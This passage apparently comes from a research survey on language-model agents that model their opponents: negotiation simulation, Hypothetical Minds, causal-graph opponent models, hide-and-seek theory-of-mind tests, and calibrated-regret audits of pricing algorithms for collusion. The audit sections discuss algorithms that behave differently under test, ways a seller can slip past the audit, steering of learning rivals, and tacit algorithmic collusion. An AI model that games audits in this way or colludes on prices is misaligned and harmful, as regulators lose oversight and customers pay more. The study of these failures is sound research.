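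The measured token use is of the same order (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). With four candidates, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens as it did without the method, and its reward was 12.1 higher. With ten candidates, it used about 29 times as many, and its reward was 12.7 higher. The difference between these two gains is much smaller than the reported uncertainty. Llama benefited from having a few more than four candidates, gaining 8.8 with four, 13.3 with six and 14.6 with ten.

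The agent can run the simulations in parallel, so extra candidates add little delay. But each simulated message responds to the one before it, so the agent still has to wait for up to eight messages in sequence before making its first move.

Running each simulation only once takes little compute but is unreliable. Suppose five candidates are equally good, and their simulated profits vary with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the five will then look about 3.5 better than it is, on average. Repeating each simulation a few times would reduce this error, but compute would grow in proportion to the number of runs.

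Instead of adding candidates, the agent can search *deeper*. In the basic method, it writes its later simulated messages without any search. A deeper version uses the whole method to choose those messages too. According to Liu and colleagues, repeating this eventually gives a best response to the imitation, but the computation required grows exponentially. With the settings above, a second level of search raises the total from 100 simulated turns to 600. They plot the results of wider and deeper search for the buyer-seller game, but don't say in the text which uses the extra computation better.

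### Hypotheses in words

In an older design, *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes explicit hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always defects", and scores them by how well they predict what the player does next.

Each hypothesis has a value V. A correct prediction counts as r = 1 and a wrong one as r = −1, and after each prediction the agent adds 0.3 × (r − V) to V. If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.76, above the threshold of 0.7, and the agent then bases its plans on that hypothesis. A single wrong prediction after that lowers V to 0.23, so the agent quickly notices when a player changes strategy. While no hypothesis is above the threshold, the agent shows the model its five best earlier attempts, writes new hypotheses and uses the latest hypothesis.

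Unlike HBA, this agent can reject every hypothesis on its list, because each one has to pass a fixed threshold. But the threshold can also reject true hypotheses about players who act partly at random. A hypothesis that predicts correctly with probability p has an average value of 2p − 1, so it needs to be right 85% of the time to average 0.7. Type A in the shared-job example cooperates 80% of the time, so even a true hypothesis about it would be right only 80% of the time and average 0.6.

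Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games, with five runs of each. In one game, players gather resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then duel. In all nine two-player scenarios of this game, the agent scored higher than three other GPT-4 agents and two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Against a player that always chose rock, it averaged 50.5, compared with 17.9 for the runner-up. Against one that always chose the best reply to the agent's previous move, it averaged 23.2, compared with 21.1. The agent also scored highest in all three scenarios of a cooking game, with a particularly large lead when its partner was skilled (628 to 403).

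Hypothetical Minds did less well in the prisoner's dilemma. OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, did best overall, although Hypothetical Minds scored higher against tit-for-tat, 52.5 to 37.4. Cross and colleagues attribute the weaker overall result partly to how their agent moved, since it often crossed the map for resources when there were closer ones.

GPT-4 could guess the right strategy without the scoring system, but not reliably. Keeping a few earlier hypotheses helped a lot, but keeping more than three added little. The agent made eight model calls per update when it had no good hypothesis and two when it had one. An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 and took 45 minutes at the time. More expensive episodes tended to go worse, because the agent made extra calls when it couldn't find a hypothesis that worked.

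### A diagram of the counterpart's reasoning

A hypothesis such as "always defects" describes what a player does but not how it decides. *SOM* (Structured Opponent Modeling; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draw a graph of how the counterpart makes its decision. At first, the graph's arrows run directly from everything the agent observes to the counterpart's action. After each round, the model suggests what the counterpart might have been thinking, and a further step turns this into intermediate points on the graph, such as what the counterpart expects others to do. The agent merges points that mean the same thing and keeps those that come up most often.

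To predict the next action, the model works through the graph one point at a time, starting from the observations. At each point it receives examples of similar reasoning from earlier rounds. The agent saves new examples only when the final prediction was correct, but this filter also lets in lucky guesses. With only two possible actions, a random guess is right half the time, and the agent would then save the reasoning that came with it, even if that reasoning was wrong.

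In one test, each player picked a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average won. GPT-4o agents that used the graph won 53% of games on average across seven kinds of opponent. Agents using the best alternative method, which has them reason explicitly about what others think they will do, won 45%. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, agents using the graph survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for those using the alternative.

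Adding the parts of the method one by one had uneven effects in the number game:

| Version | Prediction error | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate points | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare points removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With saved examples | 25.3% | 61% |

The direct arrows brought most of the improvement in prediction, but the intermediate points brought most of the improvement in winning. The graph may therefore help the agent choose its own number as well as predict the counterpart's.

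The method borrows its graphs from the study of causation, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows show dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes. An arrow from the last round's average to the counterpart's choice might predict that choice well without showing what would happen if the agent deliberately changed the average.

### When the simulator and the counterpart are different models

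An agent in a real market will often have to simulate a counterpart that runs on a different model. Nearly all of Liu and colleagues' tests involve this situation. Claude, Qwen and Llama each simulated a Gemini counterpart, and in further tests Gemini simulated each of them. As a buyer, Gemini gained 6.9 against Claude, 5.4 against Qwen and 5.6 against Llama. As a seller, it gained between 4.1 and 5.2.

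So simulation can help even when the models differ, but these results don't show how much the mismatch reduces the benefit. Measuring that would require a comparison with agents that simulate copies of themselves, but Liu and colleagues avoided this setup. When both negotiators were Gemini 2.5 Flash, they used the smaller Flash-Lite as the simulator to prevent what they call self-modelling bias.

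A mismatch between the simulated seller and the real one probably matters most in the first episode. There is no record yet, so the second model invents the simulated seller, including its production cost. If the simulated seller gives in more easily than the real one, the agent will hold out for prices it can't get. Later episodes correct the error, but only for the kinds of offer the agent has made.

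Cao and colleagues measured more directly how well one model predicts another. They had two small open models play the number game against a GPT-4o agent that reasoned step by step. Each small model predicted this counterpart first by reasoning step by step, and then by using a graph and examples that another GPT-4o agent had built while playing the same counterpart.

| Predicting model | Method | Prediction error | Games won |
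|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | its own graph | 25.3% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | step-by-step reasoning | 76.1% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o's graph | 45.8% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8B | step-by-step reasoning | 95.6% | 2% |
| Mixtral 8B | GPT-4o's graph | 65.2% | 27% |

The borrowed graph clearly helped without retraining. But the small models differ from GPT-4o in ability as well as in origin, so their larger errors don't show that a model is better at predicting its own kind. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to have several models of similar ability predict one another and themselves.

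A counterpart can also deliberately mislead the simulator. Suppose a seller refuses every price below 60 for the first five episodes. It gives up some profit, but the buyer's simulated seller will then refuse those prices too, and the buyer will raise its offers. The attacker in the patrol game profits from a similar pretence. Liu and colleagues tested their agent against three kinds of counterpart with extra ways of learning: one received advice from a critic, one reviewed selected past experiences, and one guessed the agent's private budget or cost. The simulating agent did better than all three, but none of them was trying to mislead it.

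## Hide-and-seek: can language models infer what an opponent will do?

An agent that earns more after adding a simulator may be predicting its counterpart better, or it may be making more varied offers. To find out which, researchers have to compare the agent's forecasts with the true probabilities of the counterpart's actions, which nobody knows in a real negotiation. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play against algorithms whose exact probabilities the researchers knew.

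The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which has the same payoffs as matching pennies. The seeker wins 1 point from the hider if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ, so a player that tosses a fair coin averages 0. A live match lasts 50 rounds.

Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions *theory of mind*. They often test it with stories in which a character believes something false. Language models answer many such questions correctly, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with stories that resemble these tests except that the character's belief is true, and models can still answer as if it were false. A familiar kind of story can therefore make a model look better at theory of mind than it is. Hide-and-seek avoids this problem because the model has to predict what an opponent will do while that opponent keeps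 adapting.

### Why a high score doesn't prove a good forecast

Xie and colleagues break each round into a chain of history, forecast, best response, action and payoff. The model uses the past moves to estimate the probability q that the opponent will choose place 1. It then works out the best response, which is to match the opponent's more likely choice as seeker or avoid it as hider.

As in the toy bicycle game, the seeker's choice depends only on whether its forecast is above or below one half. If q is 0.6, seekers that forecast 0.51 and 0.99 both gain 0.2 points a round on average, while one that forecasts 0.49 loses 0.2, even though 0.49 is much closer to q than 0.99 is.

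The researchers therefore score forecasts separately, by the squared difference from q. In this example, the error is 0.152 for a forecast of 0.99, 0.012 for 0.49, and 0.01 for 0.5. They compare each model's average error with that of always guessing 0.5, which doesn't require watching the opponent.

The same problem affects other games. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model correctly identified an opponent that played randomly only 26% of the time, but had an 87% probability of choosing the optimal move, which was to defect every time. Defecting is also a safe choice for a player that doesn't know whom it faces. The model was similarly likely to defect against an opponent that never forgives a defection, where doing so was a serious mistake.

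### Opponents with known beliefs

Three of the six main opponents in hide-and-seek follow simple rules. One picks at random with a fixed bias. Another, called win-stay/lose-shift, repeats a choice that won and changes one that lost. The third, the Q-learner, tracks which place has earned it more reward.

The other three try to predict the player. ToM0 learns how often the player picks each place, much as fictitious play does. ToM1 assumes that the player is learning in this way, and ToM2 also considers players that reason like ToM1. These are nested beliefs like those in the tiger problem. Before each round, the simulator can report q and the opponent's belief b, the probability the opponent gives to the player choosing place 1.

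Knowing b in one round isn't always enough to work out b in the next, because two opponents can hold the same belief now and still react differently to the player's next move. The simulator stores 2 numbers to describe the state of ToM0, 13 for ToM1 and 37 for ToM2.

Xie and colleagues test models in three ways. In live play, the model's own moves influence what the opponent does later. In fixed-history tests, the model makes forecasts from recorded matches, so every model gets the same evidence. In supplied-information tests, the researchers also tell the model something it would normally have to infer, such as the opponent's type or current belief.

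### Live play

Each live result comes from 20 matches, or 1,000 decisions. Larger models didn't consistently play better. Against ToM2, the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. A loss of 13 points means winning only 37% of rounds, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. ToM2 was evidently finding patterns in the model's choices. Against win-stay/lose-shift, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 48 out of 50 in every match in one of its roles.

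More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When it played the hider against ToM2, the open model GPT-OSS-20B won 48.4% of rounds at low reasoning effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high.

The researchers also asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against ToM2 by 9.0 points a match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its score as seeker rose by 1.7 points, which could be chance. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against win-stay/lose-shift when it wrote out these steps. The Qwen comparison uses older runs with different prompts, including an ambiguous instruction to the hider, so writing out the steps may not explain the whole drop.

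The written steps also show where a model goes wrong. In a separate set of games, an untrained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters always played the move it had named as best. But as seeker it named the right reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds, compared with 959 as hider. It often predicted one hiding place and then recommended searching the other. GPT-5.4 never made this mistake in a small pilot with fixed histories, which included 54 decisions in each of three answer formats.

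Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on examples of good replies raised its score against ToM2 by 15.8 points a match as seeker, to 2.3, and by 13.2 points as hider, to −1.2. These large gains only brought the model to about the level of coin-tossing. It may have become harder to predict without getting much better at predicting. A second version, trained to write out the steps as well, also played better in both roles. Its forecast error on six recorded matches fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131, but a constant guess would have had an error of only 0.052.

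After 600 updates of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored well against a fixed habit, win-stay/lose-shift, averaging 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider. It averaged 1.0 and 0.5 against ToM2, and lost 8.6 and 17.5 points a match to GPT-5.4. The researchers have no matching results from before this training, so they can't say how much of the success came from it.

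In another run, they rewarded the model for accurate probabilities and for making its written steps agree with one another. The steps then agreed more than 99% of the time, and the model acted consistently on its forecasts, but those forecasts were worse than a constant guess. Across 120 live matches, the model's forecast error was 0.117, compared with 0.078 for the constant guess.

### Training a model to forecast

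Xie and colleagues next trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the true value of q in recorded matches against ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2. They gave it the opponent's type, its parameters, and the starting values of the numbers that describe its state. On 60 new matches of ten rounds, the model's error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Guessing the same value every time gave an error of 0.059.

They then tested the model on another 60 matches, with and without this description. Withholding it raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. To see whether more practice would help, they trained two versions of the model further on the same examples in the same order. One version always saw the description, and the other saw it in half the examples. The table shows forecast errors over 540 decisions, excluding first rounds.

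| Version of the model | With the description | From history alone |
|---|---|---|
| After the original training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 200 more updates, description always given | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 200 more updates, description given half the time | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Practising without the description reduced the history-only error by about 32% compared with the other continuation, with no clear loss when the description was available. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0, and for ToM2 they weren't clearly better than a constant guess.

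The history-only column matters for an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent. The low errors in the other column show that the model had learned how opponents of a known type behave, which is useful only if the agent can recognise the type. HBA has an explicit rule for recognising types, but the language model had to learn something similar from examples.

The researchers also trained the model to write out the opponent's whole state before forecasting. This version had an error of 0.098 when invalid answers counted as failures and 0.070 on valid answers alone, both worse than the constant guess. It required much longer answers, and the model built each state on its own previous one, so an early mistake could affect the rest of the match.

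### Using a belief and inferring one

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and a stronger one might not have the same difficulties. Xie and colleagues therefore ran several fixed-history tests on GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to medium.

They first checked whether GPT-5.4 could follow the opponents' rules. Given the exact rules, the starting state and the latest moves, it updated the state round by round and calculated q. Its answer was within 0.001 of the true value at 52 of 54 points, so it can evidently do the arithmetic.

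GPT-5.4 then made forecasts without being told the rules or the opponent's identity. Over 216 decisions in 24 matches, its forecast error was 0.064 when it reported only q and 0.059 when it also reported b, a difference that could easily be chance. Its reports of b had an error of 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 error from guessing the same value every time.

That constant guess is hard to beat, because an error of 0.013 means the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 0.11 away from 0.5. A model that correctly infers which way the opponent leans, but overestimates how strongly, can easily do worse. The evidence that GPT-5.4 missed information in the recorded moves is stronger for forecasts of q, where a predictor trained on other matches had an error of 0.019 from the same observations. That predictor had extra training on this exact task, so the comparison shows what was possible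 but doesn't rank the two methods fairly.

In the last test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the true value of b. Suppose GPT-5.4 is hiding and learns that the seeker expects it to choose place 1 with probability 0.7. The seeker will probably look there, so GPT-5.4 should choose place 2. With its own estimate of b, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%). With the true value, it did so in 52 (96.3%), and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

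The gain depended on the belief being correct. Correct beliefs raised the expected payoff by about 0.30 points per decision compared with beliefs taken from other matches (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.39). But Xie and colleagues point out that using the belief takes only a simple rule about which way it leans. GPT-5.4 didn't have to reconstruct the opponent's reasoning, because the supplied number already contained the result.

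A deployed agent has to infer its counterpart's beliefs from the history, and GPT-5.4 did much worse at this. The benefit from supplying those beliefs shows how much the model could gain from better inference. It also suggests that a separate statistical model could produce the estimate for the language model to act on, although the researchers didn't test this with GPT-5.4 in live play.

### How far the results reach

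The 54 supplied-belief decisions come from only six matches, and decisions within a match aren't independent, so the researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling whole matches. Each of the main forecasting models was trained only once, and the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

Fixed histories also leave out how acting on a bad forecast in live play changes what the opponent learns and what the agent sees next. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the Qwen model that practised without descriptions earns more in live play. With only two hiding places, a player can often choose correctly by reacting to recent wins and losses, without any idea of what the opponent believes. The researchers suggest designing games in which reacting this way and tracking the opponent's beliefs would lead to different moves.

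The study tested only one leading proprietary model, GPT-5.4, and ran its live matches with reasoning switched off. It included no Claude or Gemini models, and newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra have not been tested on this benchmark. Extra reasoning had mixed effects on the open models, so it is hard to predict how these untested models would do.

### Other tests of theory of mind

A model can also forecast well and then fail to act on its forecast. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied a ten-round game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same activity, and each earns more from a different one. GPT-4 received 10 points when both players chose one activity and 7 when both chose the other. Its partner alternated between the two, yet GPT-4 chose the 10-point activity every time. That earns 50 points over ten rounds,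 while matching its partner each round would earn 85.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, so its failure to coordinate lay in choosing its own moves. Asking for a prediction before each choice improved coordination. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 never cooperated again in the prisoner's dilemma after the other player defected once. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which maximised its own points. Its failure to resume cooperating therefore doesn't show that it had mispredicted the other player's moves.

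Smaller models can correctly identify what a person knows but still mispredict what that person will do. For example, when a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour, a model may correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know this, then predict that the shopper will complain instead of paying. On questions that test this gap, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Providing examples with answers closed a substantial part of such gaps, even without changing the model's weights, so the model seems to have had relevant knowledge that it didn't apply by default.

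GPT-5.4's main difficulty in hide-and-seek was different, since it used beliefs well once it had them. These results shouldn't be averaged into a single theory-of-mind score, because each experiment gives the model different information and tests a different step.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in two repeated games. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that tracked their choices. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Only GPT-4.1 both earned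 more and predicted better than chance.

One likely reason is that making a prediction led the models to vary their choices. Without that step, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so an employer that learned their habits could easily exploit them. Among the seven groups of models and one of humans, those that switched choices more often tended to earn more. This supports the point about hide-and-seek that better play can come from something other than better forecasts.

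Sohail and colleagues are more positive about GPT-5. In rock-paper-scissors, it outscored people against algorithms with three different depths of reasoning. As the algorithms became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse. The researchers also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to each player's choices to estimate what the player believed. By these estimates, GPT-5 adjusted to all three depths, while people adjusted clearly only to the simplest.

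This is compatible with GPT-5.4's poor belief reports, because Sohail and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices, and many different beliefs lead to the same choice. Xie and colleagues used a stricter test, asking for the belief as a number and comparing it with the true one. In rock-paper-scissors, players whose choices showed the right adjustment more often didn't earn significantly more, so the fitted beliefs explain only part of GPT-5's success. The comparison with people is uneven, because the models received a list of the last ten rounds, while the people had to remember them.

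A model can also try to change another agent's belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making one character hold a false belief about which room an object was in. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't talk to them. It could, for example, let the character see the object in one room, send the character away and then move the object. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people, though its results varied more from one setting to another.

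The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a story. GPT-5 failed the questions for 102 of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, but it still completed 74 of those 102 (73%) when it had to act. It completed 82% of the tasks for which it answered every question correctly, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 31% and 52%.

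These tasks resemble the supplied-belief test more than live hide-and-seek. The characters start with no hidden strategy, always go where the model sends them, and believe what they see. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that real counterparts may not comply. A seller's agent might refuse to look at the evidence or question why the buyer wants to show it.

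## Auditing pricing algorithms from their sales data

A regulator may have to judge how an algorithm responds to its rivals without interacting with it. Suppose two online sellers let algorithms set their prices, and both end up charging more than competing sellers would. In the United States this is illegal only if the sellers agreed to it, and courts have recently looked for evidence of communication. But algorithms can reach high prices without communicating. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, a common learning algorithm instructed only to maximise its profit learned to keep prices high. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) points out that reading the algorithm's code would reveal no intent to collude.

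In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a statistical test of the prices and sales that a seller's algorithm records while it runs. They prefer this to running the algorithm on test inputs because software can behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's emissions controls did.

### Calibrated regret

Suppose a seller pays 2 for each unit, and its pricing algorithm sets a price of 10. It sells 4 units a day, for a daily profit of 32. At a price of 8, it would have sold 7 units a day and earned 42. If this gap of 10 a day lasts, the algorithm isn't responding to its market as a competitor would, because a competitor would have found the more profitable price and switched to it.

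Sellers also have good reasons to vary their prices. Hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays, and they can all do so without colluding. The test therefore examines each price separately. *Calibrated regret*, which many papers call swap regret, is the average gain a seller would have made by replacing each price it posted with the best alternative to that price. If the unit cost is c and the seller would sell x_t(p) units in round t at price p, its profit is u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p), and

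calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [ u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t) ].

Here p_t is the price in round t, the sum runs over all T rounds, and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price, such as replacing 10 with 8 and keeping 5. External regret is limited to rules that replace every price with the same one.

To see the difference, suppose half of all days are busy, and the seller knows in advance which ones. It posts a price of 5 on quiet days and 10 on busy days.

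| Price | Profit on a quiet day | Profit on a busy day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 (6 sold) | 24 (8 sold) |
| 8 | 6 (1 sold) | 42 (7 sold) |
| 10 | 0 (none sold) | 32 (4 sold) |

The seller earns an average of 25 a day. It would have averaged 24 by always posting 8, the best single price, so its external regret is negative. But the seller would have earned 10 more on every busy day by posting 8 instead of 10, so its calibrated regret is 5 a day. Hartline and colleagues construct a similar case in which a seller uses private information about its customers to collude with a rival and still has no external regret.

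The calculation deliberately holds the rivals' prices fixed. The seller may be keeping its price at 10 because its rival would respond to a cut by cutting its own price. With that reaction included, 10 could be the seller's most profitable price, and its policy regret could be zero. An agent that accounts for such reactions can cooperate with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but when sellers cooperate in a market, customers pay higher prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore regard algorithms that minimise policy regret as a problem in pricing. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, the pattern of prices approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices while the others keep theirs.

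### Estimating sales at prices seldom posted

The records show how much the seller sold at a price of 10, but not how much it would have sold at 8 on the same day. Random prices make it possible to estimate this. Each day the algorithm assigns a probability to every price, draws the day's price using those probabilities, and logs the probabilities, the price, and the sales.

Simply averaging sales on days when the price was 8 can mislead. In the table, a price of 8 would sell 7 units on a busy day and 1 on a quiet day, an average of 4. But if the algorithm posts 8 with probability 0.5 on busy days and 0.1 on quiet ones, five sixths of the days with that price are busy, and observed sales at that price average 6.

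The auditor corrects for this by dividing sales by the probability of the price. If the algorithm posts a price with probability π and would sell x units at it, the auditor enters x/π when the algorithm posts that price and zero when it doesn't. The expected entry is

π × (x/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = x,

which is correct for any probability above zero. On busy days the auditor enters 7/0.5 = 14 half the time, for an average of 7. On quiet days it enters 1/0.1 = 10 a tenth of the time, for an average of 1. The overall average is 4, as it should be.

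The estimate is noisy for prices the algorithm rarely posts. Suppose the algorithm posts a price of 8 with probability 0.01 and would always sell 7 units at that price. The auditor then enters 700 (7 divided by 0.01) about one day in a hundred and zero on the other days. After 10,000 days, the estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.7 units.

### The test and the data it needs

The auditor receives the logged probabilities, prices and sales, and then does the following:

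1. It estimates the sales at every price in every round.
2. For each price the seller used, it calculates the average gain from switching to each alternative and keeps the largest. It adds up these gains to get the calibrated regret.
3. It repeats the calculation for every unit cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result, since it doesn't know the seller's real cost.
4. It adds a margin for statistical error and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a target regret r.

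The margin grows when the algorithm seldom tries some prices, so a seller can't pass by supplying too little evidence.

With enough rounds, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of price levels, P is the highest price and π is now the smallest probability the algorithm gives to any price. Sales are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per round.

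With ten price levels, a minimum probability of 0.01, 95% confidence and a target regret of 5% of the highest price, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. Halving the target regret quadruples that number, and halving the minimum probability nearly quadruples it. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of rounds by only about 19%. For a seller with two prices, each with a probability of at least 0.1, the formula gives about 2 million rounds.

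An algorithm that doesn't randomise can meet the requirement by choosing a price uniformly at random in some rounds. With ten price levels and a minimum probability of 0.01, it would do this in 10% of rounds. Hartline and colleagues prove that for algorithms with vanishing regret, this raises regret by at most 10% of the highest price. That limit is twice the target in the example, although the actual increase will rarely be that large.

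These numbers are worst-case guarantees, so a real audit might need less data. Still, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the bound is large, and they recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

### How a rival can steer a seller

Many standard learning algorithms keep external regret low, so a regulator might prefer to test for that. But a rival can exploit a large family of these algorithms because they favour the action with the best total so far, and old rounds count as much as recent ones. Hartline illustrates this with a small game between a leader and a learning follower. With one of his quantities set to 0.1, the follower's payoffs are:

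| Leader's move | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Down | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The leader earns 2 when it plays Down and the follower plays Right. If the leader committed to one fixed policy, it could average at most 0.

Suppose the leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and Down for the next 1,000. The follower starts with Left, which builds up a total of 100. Once the leader switches to Down, Left loses 1 a round, so after 100 rounds its total is back to 0 and the follower moves to Right. Mid would now earn 1 a round, but its total is −900, so catching up takes the remaining 900 rounds. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, for a total of about 1,800.

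The follower finishes with a total of 0. No single action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. But playing Mid in the 900 rounds when it played Right would have earned it 900, so its calibrated regret is 0.45 a round. A learner that minimises calibrated regret keeps separate totals for the rounds in which it played Right, and these soon show that Mid is better.

Hartline and colleagues construct a pricing market in which this kind of steering benefits both sellers. Demand is stable and neither seller has private information. One seller leads the other to prices above the competitive level for a constant share of the rounds, and both earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium. Both have vanishing external regret, so they would pass an audit based on it. They couldn't sustain such prices if both had vanishing calibrated regret.

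### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 test requires the algorithm to give every price some probability in every round. Some competitive sellers would fail only because they avoid certain prices, for example by always choosing 2.99 over 3.00. The 2025 version removes this requirement by using *pessimistic calibrated regret*, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data.

The audit assumes that a higher price never increases sales. For a price that had no chance of being posted that day, the auditor uses the estimated sales at the nearest lower price that did have a chance. If no lower price had a chance, the auditor assumes that everyone buys. Suppose a market has ten buyers a day, and the possible prices are whole numbers from 6 to 10. A seller with a unit cost of 2 always posts 8, sells 7 units and makes a profit of 42.

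| Untried price | Sales the auditor assumes | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 50 |
| 9 | 7 | 49 |
| 10 | 7 | 56 |

As far as the auditor can tell, the seller could have earned 56 a day by posting a price of 10, so its pessimistic regret is 14 a day, even if 8 is the best price. The seller can clear itself by posting 7, 9 and 10 with a small probability each day. It doesn't need to try 6, because even ten sales at that price would earn less than 42.

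The test has to be pessimistic because the records would look the same if the assumed sales were the real ones. Hartline and colleagues prove that any test that reliably fails sellers with high calibrated regret must be at least this strict. The revised error margin excludes prices with zero probability, so a seller can do better by dropping a price than by posting it once in a thousand rounds.

If the seller logs only its prices and sales, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from the prices in each stretch of time, as long as the algorithm changes slowly. Nobody has yet designed a test that confirms this condition from the data.

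The audit's verdict applies only to the recorded run. A seller could secretly flip a coin at the start to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the seller would pass the audit if the coin landed on the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test of the records can reliably measure the regret of the algorithm as a whole.

### Sellers that appear to have higher costs

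A seller can pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. If the seller in the first example had a unit cost of 6, it would earn 16 at a price of 10 and 14 at a price of 8. A regulator that considers a cost of 6 plausible therefore can't object to the higher price.

This can happen even when nobody lies. In one of the 2025 paper's simulations, two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each price. They usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator allowed for a cost of 0.3.

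Those comparisons leave out the error margin. The sellers explored in only 1% of rounds and had 19 prices to choose from. If they spread that exploration evenly across the prices, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after the simulation's million rounds, even though neither seller could earn as much as 1 per round. With a margin that large, both sellers would fail the full test for lack of evidence, whatever they charged.

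Hartline and colleagues reply that regulators already face the problem of hidden costs with human sellers. They suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and requiring pricing software from outside suppliers to log the cost each seller enters. This is sensible, but it means a regulator could no longer reach a verdict from sales records alone, which was part of the audit's appeal.

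### High prices without an agreement

Prices can also rise without any agreement or threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where the first seller uses an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret. A second seller then enters and draws its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first seller does. Both can earn more than they would under competition, and neither can gain by switching algorithms.

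Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would still catch the second seller, whose calibrated regret doesn't vanish. The first seller would pass, so the regulator has to audit every seller in the market.

The audit would also fail a seller that charges too much out of ignorance. Hartline accepts that the regulator can't distinguish such a seller from one that deliberately leads the market to higher prices. The defence is that sellers use pricing algorithms to increase their profits and can easily obtain good ones, so they can comply with little effort. That is fair for a large online retailer, but a small seller could price perfectly and still fail because it has too few sales.

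Current US law doesn't treat high calibrated regret as an offence, so such an audit would need a new rule. In 2024, authorities approached pricing algorithms in other ways. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that the software let them share confidential information and align their rents. The lawsuit relies on that exchange of information. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting, but Hartline and colleagues object that the ban also excludes algorithms that would make the market more competitive.

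### Pricing by language-model agents

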